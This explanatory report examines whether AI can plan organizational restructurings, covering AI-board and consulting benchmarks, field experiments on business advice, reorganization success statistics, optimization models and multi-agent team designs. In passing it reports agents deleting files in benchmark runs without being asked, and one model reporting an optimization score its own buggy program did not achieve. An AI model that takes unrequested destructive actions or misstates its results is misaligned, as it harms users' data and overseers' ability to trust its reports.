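A board has to discuss plans, as well as analyse them, before choosing between them. In late 2025, a team led by Stanislav Shekshnia of INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of the Wharton School published *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, a comparison of human and AI boards. The AI board was a group of chatbots that talked to one another, followed the usual procedure for a board meeting, and kept a shared record in a structured memory.

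*Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) describes the study's design in more detail. Six boards of human executives and one AI board discussed the same business case, with the same agenda, in a two-hour meeting. Human experts and AI assessors then judged each board on eight criteria: decision quality, ease of implementation, collective learning, directors' participation, use of facts, fairness of process, depth of exploration, and the chair's performance.

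The AI board did better on almost every criterion. Assessors complained that the human directors kept returning to the same points, made little use of the documents they had received beforehand, and rarely turned strategy into specific targets. The AI board quoted figures from the documents, noticed inconsistencies in them, and finished with practical next steps. It did worse at building trust and at the informal side of governance.

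A single AI board is a small sample, and a different model or set of instructions might have produced a much worse meeting. The headings also favour AI to some extent. Software can give every chatbot a turn to speak and make sure each has read the documents, which helps with participation, fairness and the use of facts. Only decision quality and ease of implementation are about the decisions themselves, and nobody carried out the decisions to see whether they worked. AI assessors may also prefer AI writing.

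A report or discussion can be rated highly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues showed this in a 2023 experiment, summarized by Allen and McDonald, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). On many tasks, consultants with access to GPT-4 finished more than 25% faster and did work that graders rated over 40% higher. On a business case that required making sense of messy data from a particular company, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation, yet graders still rated their write-ups higher. Today's models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a client who can't check the analysis would have just as much trouble spotting the rest.

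### What the tests leave out

In a real redesign, somebody has to find out how the work is done before anyone can analyse it. Learning how people really work together was a common difficulty for the consultants Worren and colleagues surveyed. A good interviewer notices when an employee avoids a subject, and raises it later with someone else. APEX-Agents had 31 consulting tasks on surveys and interviews, but in each case other people had already asked the questions, and its instructions forbid agents to ask for clarification.

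A redesign depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have never put into words. Mercor's worlds contain every file that an agent needs, because otherwise the grading would be unfair. A real company may have no file explaining why two departments check the same form, or the file may be wrong. The BCG Henderson Institute, BCG's research arm, makes a similar criticism of laboratory tests in general, saying that executives often have poor data and face problems that keep changing and that nobody has defined for them.

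*Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, points out that the battery simulation also leaves out office politics. When an AI model cuts research on supercapacitors, no engineer objects and no sales manager argues for a larger share of the budget. In a real restructuring, the people who supply the information often stand to gain or lose from the plan, so an AI that trusts every document equally could recommend whatever the best-organized department wants.

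The same essay describes Mari Sako's division of professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. Sako expects AI to help increasingly with diagnosis and parts of inference, but thinks treatment, which includes carrying out a decision in a particular setting, will be the hardest to automate. The available tests fit this order quite well, since they are mostly about diagnosis and inference. That may partly reflect what is easy to test, because checking an exact revenue figure takes seconds, but it may take a year to find out whether a new reporting line works.

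Responsibility is even harder to test. An agent that gets the Brightpath figures wrong only loses a mark, but a consultancy that gives bad advice can lose the client, and the managers who follow the advice can lose their jobs. The Cambridge researchers concluded that AI could not take on the full responsibility of a chief executive, although GPT-4o did well in their game. Small errors also matter more once an AI can act on its own conclusions. Agents deleted files in 36 of the 30,720 attempts at the original APEX-Agents tasks, although no task had asked them to. That rate, about one attempt in 850, may be tolerable in a test but not in a payroll system.

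None of these tests includes an actual restructuring task. The original APEX-Agents divided its 160 consulting tasks into eight kinds, and none was organization design. The closest was operations analysis, with 23 tasks. Only five tasks required strategy recommendations. In the battery simulation, a player can change prices and budgets but can't merge two departments or give anyone a new manager. The board experiment measured how well a group discussed a business case, but a plan for a new structure needs much more detail than a two-hour meeting can produce.

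When proposing a structure, designers often borrow from other firms, as Ford did when it compared its accounts department with Mazda's. *Can AI Do Strategy?* describes a related study by Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam of how well people and eight AI models match business problems with useful analogies. People often overlooked a good analogy but rarely chose a bad one. The AI models found nearly all the good ones, along with many that sounded plausible but did not fit. For a redesign, this suggests using AI to collect examples from other firms and having people who know the organization reject most of them.

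Mercor's method of building worlds could be adapted to test how well AI restructures a firm. Experts could play the clerks, supervisors and department heads of an invented insurer, each with private knowledge and something to lose. The agent would have to interview them, work out how applications really move through the firm, and propose new jobs, reporting lines and decision rights. Graders could check whether the agent had discovered the hidden facts and identified what else would have to change, such as the pay scheme. A team of human consultants should do the same task for comparison. The insurer could not be based on Mutual Benefit, because any recent model has probably been trained on accounts of it.

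## Do organizations do better when they follow the advice?

A client may ignore a highly rated report or carry it out badly, or the plan may not suit the firm. To learn whether advice helps, researchers have to compare firms that received it with similar firms that did not. The best such comparison used human consultants and gives a baseline for judging AI.

### Free consulting in Indian textile mills

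In 2008, a research team offered free consulting to 66 textile firms near Mumbai, and 17 accepted. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues report in *Does Management Matter?* (2011) that most of the firms that refused thought they needed no help or could not spare their senior managers for about a day a week. The 17 firms averaged about 270 employees, and every director belonged to the owning family.

J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* describes a randomized experiment with 17 firms. Consultants from a large international firm spent a month at each plant, measured its performance and wrote recommendations. At 11 firms chosen at random, the consultants stayed four more months to help introduce 38 standard practices. For instance, workers began to record each quality defect by type, and managers reviewed the records daily. The other six firms received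 only the recommendations.

The extra help raised productivity by about 17% within a year and cut quality defects by roughly half. The researchers estimated that it increased profit by $325,000 per plant per year. In their first draft, they had estimated gains of 11% in productivity and $230,000 in profit. A firm would have paid about $250,000 for the consulting at commercial rates, so it would have recovered the fee in about nine months, based on the later profit estimate.

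Seventeen firms is a small sample, so Bloom and colleagues used permutation tests. These tests reassign the "treated" label among the firms and check how often chance alone produces an effect as large as the one observed. With 11 of the 17 firms treated, there are 12,376 ways to assign the label.

Both groups received a report with recommendations, so the experiment measured the value of help in following them but not the value of the report itself. A firm that asks an AI for a report and then works alone is more like one of the six comparison firms.

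Most of the 38 practices were routines, but one structural change followed. Once better records made it easier to check on plant managers, owners gave them more power over hiring, investment and pay. The researchers concluded that the firms had not adopted the practices earlier mainly because they did not know about them or doubted they would be profitable. The firms could adopt them without waiting for succession, but they needed knowledge and help using it.

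*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread between firms. Managers leaving and directors having too little time were among the most common explanations for dropping a practice.

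### How often reorganizations succeed

Large companies' reorganizations have no comparable experiment behind them, and the figures people quote are much weaker. The most popular is that 70% fail. Dhar, Ellmer and Jameson (2026), in *We found the real reason 70% of transformations fail*, repeat it and add that the rate has not improved in decades. Hughes, in *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?*, examined five publications that gave this figure and found no valid and reliable evidence for it. One of the five was by Michael Hammer, who reported the Mutual Benefit case, and James Champy. Another, by Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria, called the figure a "brutal fact" but gave no source, according to StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?*

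Other rates have a source, usually a consulting firm's own research. McKinsey has published at least three surveys of executives: the one with a question about morale, *The secrets of successful organizational redesigns*, and *The new rules for getting your operating model redesign right*. Bain's *What do successful reorganizers know* draws on the firm's study of 57 reorganizations, which *The Decision-Driven Organization* dates to 2000–2006. *A change too far?* (Amble, 2003) reports a survey for the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, a British professional body.

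| Reported success rate | Source | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | McKinsey, early survey of executives | Finished on time, met every objective and added value |
| 21% | McKinsey, 2014 survey of executives | Fully carried out, met its objectives and improved performance |
| Under a third | Bain, 57 reorganizations | "Meaningful" improvement in performance |
| About 60% | Amble, survey of over 800 executives | Real improvement in performance |
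| 63% | McKinsey, 2025 survey of 2,000 executives | Met most objectives and improved performance |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the last column. In the survey with the 8% success rate, 69% of the executives at listed companies who could answer also said their redesign had increased shareholder value. NOBL's *Why Reorgs Fail and How to Get Them Right* cites McKinsey for an 80% failure rate, which probably comes from one of these surveys. Yet Heidari-Robinson and Heywood, who also ran a McKinsey survey, write in *Getting Reorgs Right* that two-thirds of reorganizations bring at least some improvement. Their book *ReOrg* relies on answers from 1,800 executives in 2010.

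The 21% figure includes many redesigns that never took effect. Nearly half of the executives said their companies had abandoned the plan before making any changes, so about two in five of the completed redesigns succeeded. McKinsey presents the rise to 63% by 2025 as progress, but the later survey required a redesign to meet only "most" of its objectives. McKinsey also reports 97% success among companies that followed all nine of its rules. It picked those nine from 21 candidates because they correlated with success in the same survey, so a high success rate among companies that followed them was likely. Executives who are pleased with a result may also remember the planning as better than it was.

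Leaders are also more confident than employees that reorganizations will succeed. In a survey of nearly 1,000 people, Bain's *88% of leaders are confident their reorganization will deliver* (2026) found that only 36% of employees shared their leaders' confidence.

According to *The Decision-Driven Organization*, nearly half of chief executives start a reorganization within their first two years. In McKinsey's early survey, redesigns that began because a new leader wanted change had the highest share of reported harm, at 14%, but cost-cutting redesigns were close behind at 12%.

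Firms' results are a better guide than executives' opinions. In *Reconfiguration, restructuring and firm performance*, Girod and Whittington followed large American corporations from 1985 to 2004. Sweeping reorganizations were generally associated with better performance, while smaller ones that kept the firm's existing organizing principles were associated with worse performance. But firms chose their own reorganizations, and those with good prospects may have been more willing to attempt sweeping ones.

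### AI advice for Kenyan businesses

In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) found that AI can write business plans comparable to those of entrepreneurs. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya to test whether AI advice makes a business earn more. They gave a randomly chosen group access to a business assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, then compared the group's revenues and profits with those of the other entrepreneurs.

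*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that an AI assistant had no clear effect on average, but had opposite effects on weak and strong performers. Entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who were doing well may have gained over 15%. The two effects differed by more than 0.20 standard deviations. The evidence for this difference is stronger than the evidence for the strong performers' gain, which could still be due to chance.

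The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which suggestions the entrepreneurs chose to follow. For example, an assistant might suggest a price cut, a loan and a new product to two shopkeepers. One might reject the price cut because customers wouldn't notice it, while the other cuts prices and loses profit margin that the shop needed.

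When an AI only advises, the result depends partly on the judgment of the person who takes the advice. This is a problem for the idea that AI could supply missing knowledge, because the firms that lack it most may also be the worst at choosing among suggestions. The Indian mills had consultants on site for months to help them choose, but they were also far larger businesses, so the comparison is loose.

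GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably give fewer bad suggestions. It could also collect more information about the business and recommend one course of action instead of several. It is unclear whether these changes would help weak performers, since they would still decide what to do with the recommendation.

### Teaching startups where to use AI

A more recent experiment is closer to redesign. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning studied what they call the mapping problem, which is finding out where and how AI creates value in a firm's production. The abstract gives results for 515 young, fast-growing startups in a program run by INSEAD, a business school.

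All the startups received AI models, usage credits, and technical training. According to *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, a summary of the paper, the groups differed only in what they studied in a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 startups in the control group studied ordinary entrepreneurship, such as how to identify customers. The 255 in the treatment group studied companies that had reorganized around AI. One, FazeShift, had automated all eight steps of collecting payments from customers. At another, Gamma, a single product manager could release new features without an engineering team.

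| Outcome | Treatment group compared with control group |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of winning paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% lower |
| Demand for labour | No change |

Some founders changed a lot about how their firms worked. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field-services startup that handed the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff to a chain of AI modules.

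A few big winners may account for much of the near-doubling in average revenue, because the largest gains were at the 90th percentile and above. The typical startup may have gained far less. If nine firms in ten earned the same as before and the tenth earned ten times as much, average revenue would also be 1.9 times as high. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the trial's registration, lists revenue as a secondary outcome. The primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and survival six months later, but results from a ten-week program can't cover survival at six months.

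The fall in investment sought should also be interpreted cautiously, because the registration defines it as how much founders expected to need. One case study described a company that had used AI to delay raising venture capital. Founders may have lowered their estimates partly because they had just heard that story.

Even so, the experiment is good evidence that knowing how to reorganize around AI can be scarcer than AI itself. People chose the examples and taught the workshops, and founders decided what to change, so the experiment did not test whether an AI could have proposed the changes. The startups also had few old routines to unlearn, unlike the older American factories that lost productivity after adopting AI.

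### Measuring the effect of a restructuring

A single firm that restructures gives much weaker evidence than any of these experiments, because nobody can observe how the firm would have done over the same period under its old structure. Block's plan to let AI carry information between its staff will therefore be hard to judge, however well the company does.

Comparing results before and after doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an insurer reorganizes one branch and its average time to process an application falls from 20 days to 12. In the same year the company installs new software everywhere, and a branch that kept its old structure improves from 20 days to 15. A better estimate subtracts the second change from the first:

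effect = (20 − 12) − (20 − 15) = 3 days

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two branches would have improved equally without the reorganization. That assumption may be wrong, because managers often reorganize a unit after an unusually bad year, and the next year tends to be better whatever they do.

Timing can also make a good redesign look bad. Six months after the change, staff may be demoralized or still learning their new jobs. By the time the benefits appear, the firm may have changed its products or its chief executive, or reorganized again, which makes the redesign's effect hard to isolate.

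### A trial of AI-proposed structures

To measure the value of an AI's proposals, researchers would need many similar organizations, or one company with many similar branches. For each organization or branch, an AI and a team of consultants could each write a full plan from the same interviews and records. Researchers would then randomly assign it to adopt the AI's plan, adopt the consultants' plan, or keep its current structure. Managers should not know who wrote their plan, and they should get the same help carrying it out whichever plan they receive. Otherwise, the trial might measure trust in consultants or the value of the help.

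The Kenyan results are a reason to add another group of branches, whose managers see the AI's suggestions and pick the ones they like. If these branches did worse than those that adopted the AI's whole plan, the problem would be how managers chose among the suggestions.

Researchers should name the outcomes in advance, such as processing times, errors, costs and resignations, and take them from company records over at least two years. They should also keep every branch in the group it was assigned by lottery, even if its managers abandon the plan, because dropping those branches would leave plans that proved unworkable out of the results.

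The trial would have to be large. For the usual statistical standards, which give an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a rough rule is

branches per group = 16 / d²

where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. To detect a difference of 0.2, about the size of the gap in Kenya, each group needs 400 branches. Frequent measurement reduces the number, and the Indian researchers made up for having few plants partly by collecting about 100 weeks of data on each. At the $75,000 or so that they spent per treated plant, 400 branches would cost $30 million. An AI could make the plans much cheaper, but not necessarily the months of help that follow.

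Branches also copy each other, as plants in the same Indian firm did, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups. Researchers could assign whole regions by lottery instead, but they would then have fewer units to compare. Even then, the trial would test only how to organize a branch. A company has just one head office, so a trial of head-office structures would need hundreds of companies willing to have theirs chosen by lottery.

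## How much of an organization's structure can be computed?

People have to work in a new structure for months before anyone knows how well it works. If a firm could calculate what each structure would cost, it could compare thousands of them before moving anybody. Operations research has methods for this, which airlines and factories have long used to schedule crews and machines.

### Grouping four teams

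An operations research model needs choices, an objective that gives each option a score, and constraints that rule some options out. Suppose a company wants to divide four teams, A, B, C and D, between two units. The choice is which teams share a unit. The objective is to minimize the time spent on handoffs, in which one team passes work to another. The constraint is that each unit has room for two teams.

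The company's records show 10 handoffs a week between A and B, 8 between C and D, 6 between A and C, 5 between B and D, and 1 each between A and D and between B and C. A handoff takes one hour inside a unit and three hours across units.

| Grouping | Handoffs inside units | Handoffs across units | Weekly cost | Cost with nine more A–C contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB/CD | 18 | 13 | 57 hours | 84 hours |
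| AC/BD | 11 | 20 | 71 hours | 80 hours |
| AD/BC | 2 | 29 | 89 hours | 116 hours |

Based on the recorded figures, AB/CD is clearly the best grouping. But suppose people in A also phone people in C nine times a week to sort out problems, and nobody logs the calls. If those calls count the same as other handoffs, AC/BD becomes the best grouping, and a company that relied on its records would choose the wrong structure.

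The three-hour estimate matters much less. Any figure above one hour gives the same ranking, because the best grouping is always the one that keeps the most handoffs inside units. A designer should therefore spend more effort counting contacts than timing them. Seven missing A–C contacts a week would produce a tie, and eight would change the answer. Asking the two teams whether they could have eight unrecorded contacts is easier than measuring every conversation in the company.

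The result also depends on the limit of two teams per unit. Without it, a single unit containing all four would have the lowest total, at 31 hours. The limit stands in for factors that the objective leaves out, such as the time a manager needs for each team.

With four teams, a person can check every option by hand, but the number of options grows very quickly:

| Teams | Ways to form two equal units | Ways to form any number of units of any size |
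|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 126 | 115,975 |
| 20 | 92,378 | about 52 trillion |

These figures cover only the grouping of teams, before anyone has chosen managers or decision rights. A solver, software that searches for the best option, can discard a whole family of groupings without checking each one, once it has proved that none could beat the best found so far. No known method is fast for every large problem of this kind, but solvers often find a good answer without proving that it is the best.

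### Early attempts to compute a design

Baligh, Burton and Obel (1996) describe an expert system for organizational design called the Organizational Consultant, or OrgCon. Users entered a firm's size, strategy, technology, ownership and environment, along with its managers' preferences, and the software applied its stored knowledge to recommend a structure. The software came with a book, *Strategic Organizational Diagnosis and Design*. In a review of the book, Goldspink notes that OrgCon relied on contingency theory, which holds that the best structure depends on a firm's circumstances.

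OrgCon's advice was about general properties, such as how complex or centralized the firm should be. It could not have chosen between AB/CD and AC/BD, because it did not work from counts of who dealt with whom. Its developers improved it by applying it to cases and revising its knowledge base. That process can bring the advice closer to experts' opinions, but it does not test whether firms gain by following the advice.

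At Stanford, Raymond Levitt and his colleagues built the Virtual Design Team, a simulation of people working on a project. The user lists the tasks, which tasks depend on each other, who does them and who reports to whom. Each simulated worker has limited time. When a problem comes up, the worker may have to ask a manager, who may already have other problems waiting. The simulation shows where work piles up and how late the project is likely to finish. The user can then change the structure and run the simulation again.

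Its best-known forecast was for a rocket that Lockheed was developing in the 1990s. By the Stanford group's account, the simulation predicted that the outside contractor for the rocket's cables would be overloaded and delay the project. Lockheed's managers did not change the plan, and the delay happened. One correct forecast, reported by the people who built the model, is weak evidence of how often the model is right. The case does show that a correct forecast doesn't help if managers don't act on it.

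The group later studied Team-X, a team of specialists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory who work together in intensive sessions. *Observation, Theory, and Simulation of Integrated Concurrent Engineering* (Chachere, Kunz and Levitt, 2004) compares such a team to a racing car, for which a small bump can be disastrous. Team-X therefore structures its tasks before a session starts. If AI speeds up the work itself, a badly placed approval step could likewise account for more of the total delay.

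### Turning a written problem into a model

Before a solver can work on a problem, someone, usually a specialist, has to translate the manager's description of it into choices, an objective and constraints. A language model that did this reliably would let far more managers use solvers.

The leading models usually solve short problems but fail on most larger ones. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models solved 90% to 96% of the problems in NL4Opt, a set of short word problems much like the four-team example, but only 28% to 41% of those in MIPLIB-NL. According to *OptSkills* (2026), the 223 problems in MIPLIB-NL come from existing optimization models and can have up to a million variables (quantities the solver can choose) and constraints. One smaller model, trained specially for optimization,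 scored 98% on NL4Opt and 1.4% on MIPLIB-NL, so success on short word problems is a poor guide to success on larger ones.

However, Zhang and colleagues accept an answer only if its objective value is within one part in a million of the correct one. A plan that cost 0.1% too much would fail, although most companies would be happy with it.

*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real practice. It used 31 tasks built from projects for which clients had hired operations researchers, with a total value of $3.68 million. Each of 11 AI models received the client's brief and data files, and could question a simulated client that supplied facts about the business but no technical help. Wang and colleagues then checked whether each plan was feasible, meaning it broke none of the client's firm rules, and compared its objective value with the expert plan's.

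xAI's Grok 4.6 did best. It produced feasible plans 88.4% of the time, and those plans were 97.9% as good as the experts'. An infeasible plan scores zero, so the overall score is the product of the two:

0.884 × 0.979 ≈ 0.87

The experts score 1 by definition. The feasible plans from five of the other models slightly beat the experts' plans on average, but these models broke the rules more often than Grok did. The models therefore failed mainly by breaking rules, and only rarely by producing a poor plan that followed them.

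The comparison overstates how well experts typically perform, because the benchmark includes only projects whose solutions the clients had accepted, leaving out the experts' failures. The true gap between the best model and a typical expert may be smaller than 13 points, or zero.

Results also depend heavily on the tasks and the pass mark. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) required plans to be feasible and to reach a set level of quality. The best agent passed 35.5% of the 107 tasks and 20.6% of the hard ones.

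### A reorganization task

Tests of AI on consultants' work have included no restructuring, but one operations research benchmark does. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Opti-Agent-Bench*, asked AI models to write a program that splits a software company's engineers into two product lines. The program receives a table of how often each pair of engineers worked together over six months. It also has to follow four rules:

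- Each line has at least three engineers and at most 70% of the total.
- Each line has at least one engineer who builds user interfaces.
- Each line has at least two senior engineers.
- Mentors stay with the people they mentor.

The company in the published example has 12 engineers, and the size rule allows only 1,749 splits, so a computer can try them all instantly. The best possible score is 189, and three of the five models reached it. Qwen3.5-Plus also reported 189, but its program had a bug and produced a split that scored 175. Kimi-K2.5 mainly wrote a program to score a split someone else had proposed, rather than find one.

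The graders marked down programs that tried every split, since that method would not work at a large company. All five models are well behind current ones, which would probably avoid these particular mistakes. The false 189 is still a useful warning, because a manager who read only the report would have had no reason to doubt it. Anyone could have caught the error by adding up the score of the proposed split.

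### Common errors

Many mistakes are harder to catch, because the program runs normally but solves the wrong problem. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, estimates that only 21% to 31% of failures are pure coding errors. Those usually produce an error message that the AI can use to fix the code. But if the AI leaves out a rule, the solver still returns an answer, often one that looks better than it should.

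Missing rules are common. In *Opt-Verifier* (2026), missing constraints accounted for 37.3% of the errors on NL4Opt and 20% on a harder set of problems. *OptArgus* (2026), a system for detecting such errors, includes a category for default business rules that belong in a model even if the problem description omits them. A reorganization has many such rules. For example, nobody may think to write down that an auditor cannot report to the manager whose accounts the auditor checks.

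One way to find a missing rule is to change it and see whether the answer changes. In the four-team example, raising the limit from two teams per unit to four should reduce the lowest total from 57 hours to 31. If the program gives 31 both times, it is missing the limit. The change has to be large enough, because raising the limit only to three would leave the lowest total at 57 even in a correct program. The survey describes a method of this kind, ReLoop, that raised Claude Opus's rate of correct models from 22.6% to 31.1%, though most of the models were still wrong.

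Data can also cause errors. Liu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *NLData2Opt*, made the data in existing optimization problems more like a company's. They moved the figures into separate tables, then added irrelevant columns, hid figures that the AI had to calculate from others, or replaced figures with past values from which it had to forecast. Even the stronger models averaged no higher than 0.77 out of 1. Irrelevant columns did little harm at first, but scores fell when the columns resembled the right ones. A company's table of emails between teams could cause the same problem, since it resembles a table of handoffs.

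Liu and colleagues also found that poor forecasts did not explain all of the losses. Some models forecast a figure correctly but didn't use it in the optimization. The newest models they tested included Claude Opus 4.6, so current models probably score higher.

A good human analyst would go back to the client when something looked odd, but AI models seldom do. In Wang and colleagues' test, the models asked 87% to 98% of their questions before writing any code for the solver. The few later questions were often useful. For one model, 71% of the questions it asked while fixing a complete draft led to a confirmed solution to a problem, whereas no model exceeded 37% for questions asked at the start. The comparison is a little unfair, because many early questions only ask for a rule rather than address a specific problem. But a draft makes better questions possible. An analyst who sees that AB/CD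 scores best because it separates A from C has reason to ask whether those two teams talk more than the records show.

### Scheduling machines at Google

AI has improved an allocation in daily use at Google's data centres, where a system called Borg decides which machine runs each computing job. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, which then goes to waste. VentureBeat calls this problem "stranded resources".

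Google used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that designs algorithms, to look for a better rule for placing jobs. According to Google Cloud, language models suggest changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the system selects and combines promising versions for the next round. By May 2025, Borg had used the resulting rule for more than a year. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. The figure is Google's own, but the company had every reason to measure it carefully because even a small fraction of its computing is worth a lot of money.

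AlphaEvolve suits problems where "progress can be clearly and systematically measured", according to its developers (quoted in Tech Brew, 2025). Borg's problem is one of these. Each machine reports its free memory, and engineers can test a new rule on records of past jobs before using it. If the rule works badly, they can restore the old one the same day. A computing job also loses nothing when it moves to another machine.

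People differ from computing jobs in all these ways. An accountant who moves to another unit may lose a good manager, a chance of promotion, or colleagues who know which forms matter. Moving the accountant back does not fully undo the damage, and a record of last year's work can't show how the accountant would have behaved under a different manager. The methods should therefore transfer best to decisions that resemble Borg's, such as assigning delivery routes or balancing caseloads between similar offices. Teams of AI agents are an intermediate case, since developers can rerun the same task under many different structures.

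### Choosing the objective

Fu and colleagues' reorganization task has an objective that many managers would reject. The imaginary company wants to separate engineers who often work together, on the theory that their friendships will keep the two product lines in touch. The four-team example has the opposite goal, which is to minimize contact across units. If the company in that example adopted Fu and colleagues' objective, its best grouping on the recorded figures would be AD/BC, which has the most hours of cross-unit contact of the three.

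Separating close colleagues may spread knowledge, while keeping them together saves time. A solver can find the best grouping for either goal but can't determine which goal the company should have. The company can ask for both groupings or give each goal a weight. If it uses weights, its managers have to agree on them, and the sales director and the head of engineering are unlikely to choose the same ones.

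Computation can still make such a dispute more productive. If the grouping the engineers prefer adds two hours a week, the managers may decide that the difference isn't worth arguing over. They may also find a grouping that does well on both measures. An objective that leaves out something important is more dangerous when an AI can act on the result without approval.

### Informal work and changing behaviour

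Records are better at capturing formal steps than favours, warnings and quick questions, and the nine unrecorded calls between A and C are a small example of this. An AI could read far more messages than a consultant, but it would still miss conversations that leave no record. Closer monitoring might fill some of the gaps, though employees may respond by moving sensitive conversations elsewhere.

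Even complete records describe work under the old structure. A and B may exchange so much work because they already share a manager. If the company separated them, they might find ways to need each other less, or stop sharing information they should share. The model treats the number of handoffs as fixed, although the redesign may change it.

People may also change the figures on purpose. If A's manager wants to join C and knows how the company will choose, he or she can make AC/BD the best answer by logging eight invented contacts a week. The data are most trustworthy before people learn how the company will use them, so a method that worked well the first time could work less well the second time.

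Studying such reactions takes experiments with people as well as simulations. In *The Science of Organizational Design*, Burton and Obel (2018) examined the M-form, a company made up of largely self-contained divisions. They used a computer simulation to study coordination and a laboratory experiment to study how incentives affect opportunism. The M-form did well overall, but only under certain conditions. A simulation can include selfish managers if its designer thinks of them, but the designer may not predict what those managers will do.

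### Choices that depend on each other

A company that can't calculate the best structure might hope to reach it through many small improvements. This fails when the value of one change depends on another. Mutual Benefit's case managers, for example, needed shared databases to do their job. The following scores are invented, but they show the difficulty:

| | Paper files | Shared databases |
|---|---|---|
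| **Specialized clerks** | 5 | 4 |
| **Case managers** | 3 | 9 |

A firm with clerks and paper files scores 5. If it installs databases but keeps the clerks' jobs as they are, it pays for a system it hardly uses, and its score falls to 4. If it appoints case managers without the databases, they spend their days looking for files, and its score falls to 3. Making both changes raises the score to 9, but a manager who tests one change at a time and keeps only improvements will never get there.

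Daniel Levinthal's *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997) turns this idea into a general model. Each possible form of an organization is a point on a map, and its performance is the height at that point. If the choices that make up a form don't affect each other, the map has one hill, and a firm can reach the top by always stepping upwards. Interactions between choices create many peaks. A firm that climbs step by step ends up on a peak near its starting point, so its form at founding still influences its form long afterwards.

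The map can have many peaks. Suppose an organization makes ten yes-or-no choices, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 possible forms. A form is a peak if it performs better than all ten forms that differ from it by one choice. In the extreme case, where changing any choice gives the organization a new, random level of performance, each form has a 1 in 11 chance of being the best of those 11. The map would therefore have about 1,024 / 11 ≈ 93 peaks on average, most of them well below the highest.

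Real organizations are less random than this, and researchers disagree about how rugged the resulting landscapes are. *Interdependence, Complementarity, and Ruggedness of Performance Landscapes* points out that some earlier models have a single peak while others have many. A firm may gain little from a plan computed by AI if its landscape is smooth, because it can improve safely in small steps. A good plan could help much more on a rugged landscape, where it could take the firm directly to a distant peak.

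Levinthal's model also suggests which firms most need a large change. In the model, tightly coupled organizations, in which many choices depend on each other, often failed when their environment changed. Those that successfully changed many things at once were much more likely to survive. Loosely coupled organizations could adapt in small steps, so large changes made less difference to their survival. This may help explain why Girod and Whittington found better results after sweeping reorganizations than after limited ones, although they did not test that explanation.

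A computer could compare all 1,024 forms in a moment if it were given each one's performance. But the firm has usually tried only one of them and perhaps seen a few others at its competitors. For the rest, the AI has to rely on a model of how the choices interact, and the model's errors are likely to be largest for the forms least like any that have been tried. A firm can stop or reverse a small change that goes wrong, but by the time it discovers that the model overrated a very different form, it may already have dismantled its old structure.

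## What happens when AI organizes teams of AI agents?

A team of AI agents can return to an earlier structure in seconds, which is hard for a company that has dismantled its old one. Software can copy an agent, give it another role or delete it, so the team never has to wait for one member to take over from another. Testing structures is also far cheaper than in a company, where a trial in 400 branches might cost $30 million. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *From Skills to Talent* that their team of agents cost about $7 per software project. At that price, two groups of 400 runs would cost less than $6,000.

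### How a team works

Each agent in a team has instructions that describe its role, and usually a set of tools. In a team analysing a merger, one agent might read official filings while another reads the news and a third estimates the effect on operations. A coordinator divides the work and combines the findings. The agents exchange messages or use a shared record, and a reviewer may check each result before the team builds on it. Often all the agents are copies of one model, and only their instructions differ.

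How a team of agents is arranged affects how much they have to communicate. If every agent can message every other, a team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, which is 28 for eight agents and 496 for 32. If one agent coordinates and the others communicate only through it, eight agents have 7 links and 32 have 31. But a coordinator can become a bottleneck, and a message usually contains only part of what its sender has read. An agent working alone keeps everything in one memory until that memory is full.

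### Teams that choose part of their structure

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) models a team of AI agents on a company. For each question, three agents acting as executives can assign a drafter alone, add a reviewer, or add both a reviewer and a specialist. They also choose skills for the drafter and specialist from a list of six. Another agent then writes the final answer, and a last one checks its format. The AI chooses the staff for each question but can't change the team's layers, which people designed.

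The study compared this hierarchy with a single agent and with a flat team that had similar roles but no layers. With OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the scores out of 100 were:

| Test | Single agent | Flat team | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue: combining facts from several passages | 51.3 | 50.3 | 69.0 |
| MuSR: reasoning about long stories | 29.0 | 62.5 | 64.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0: reading comprehension, with some unanswerable questions | 31.3 | 28.8 | 63.4 |

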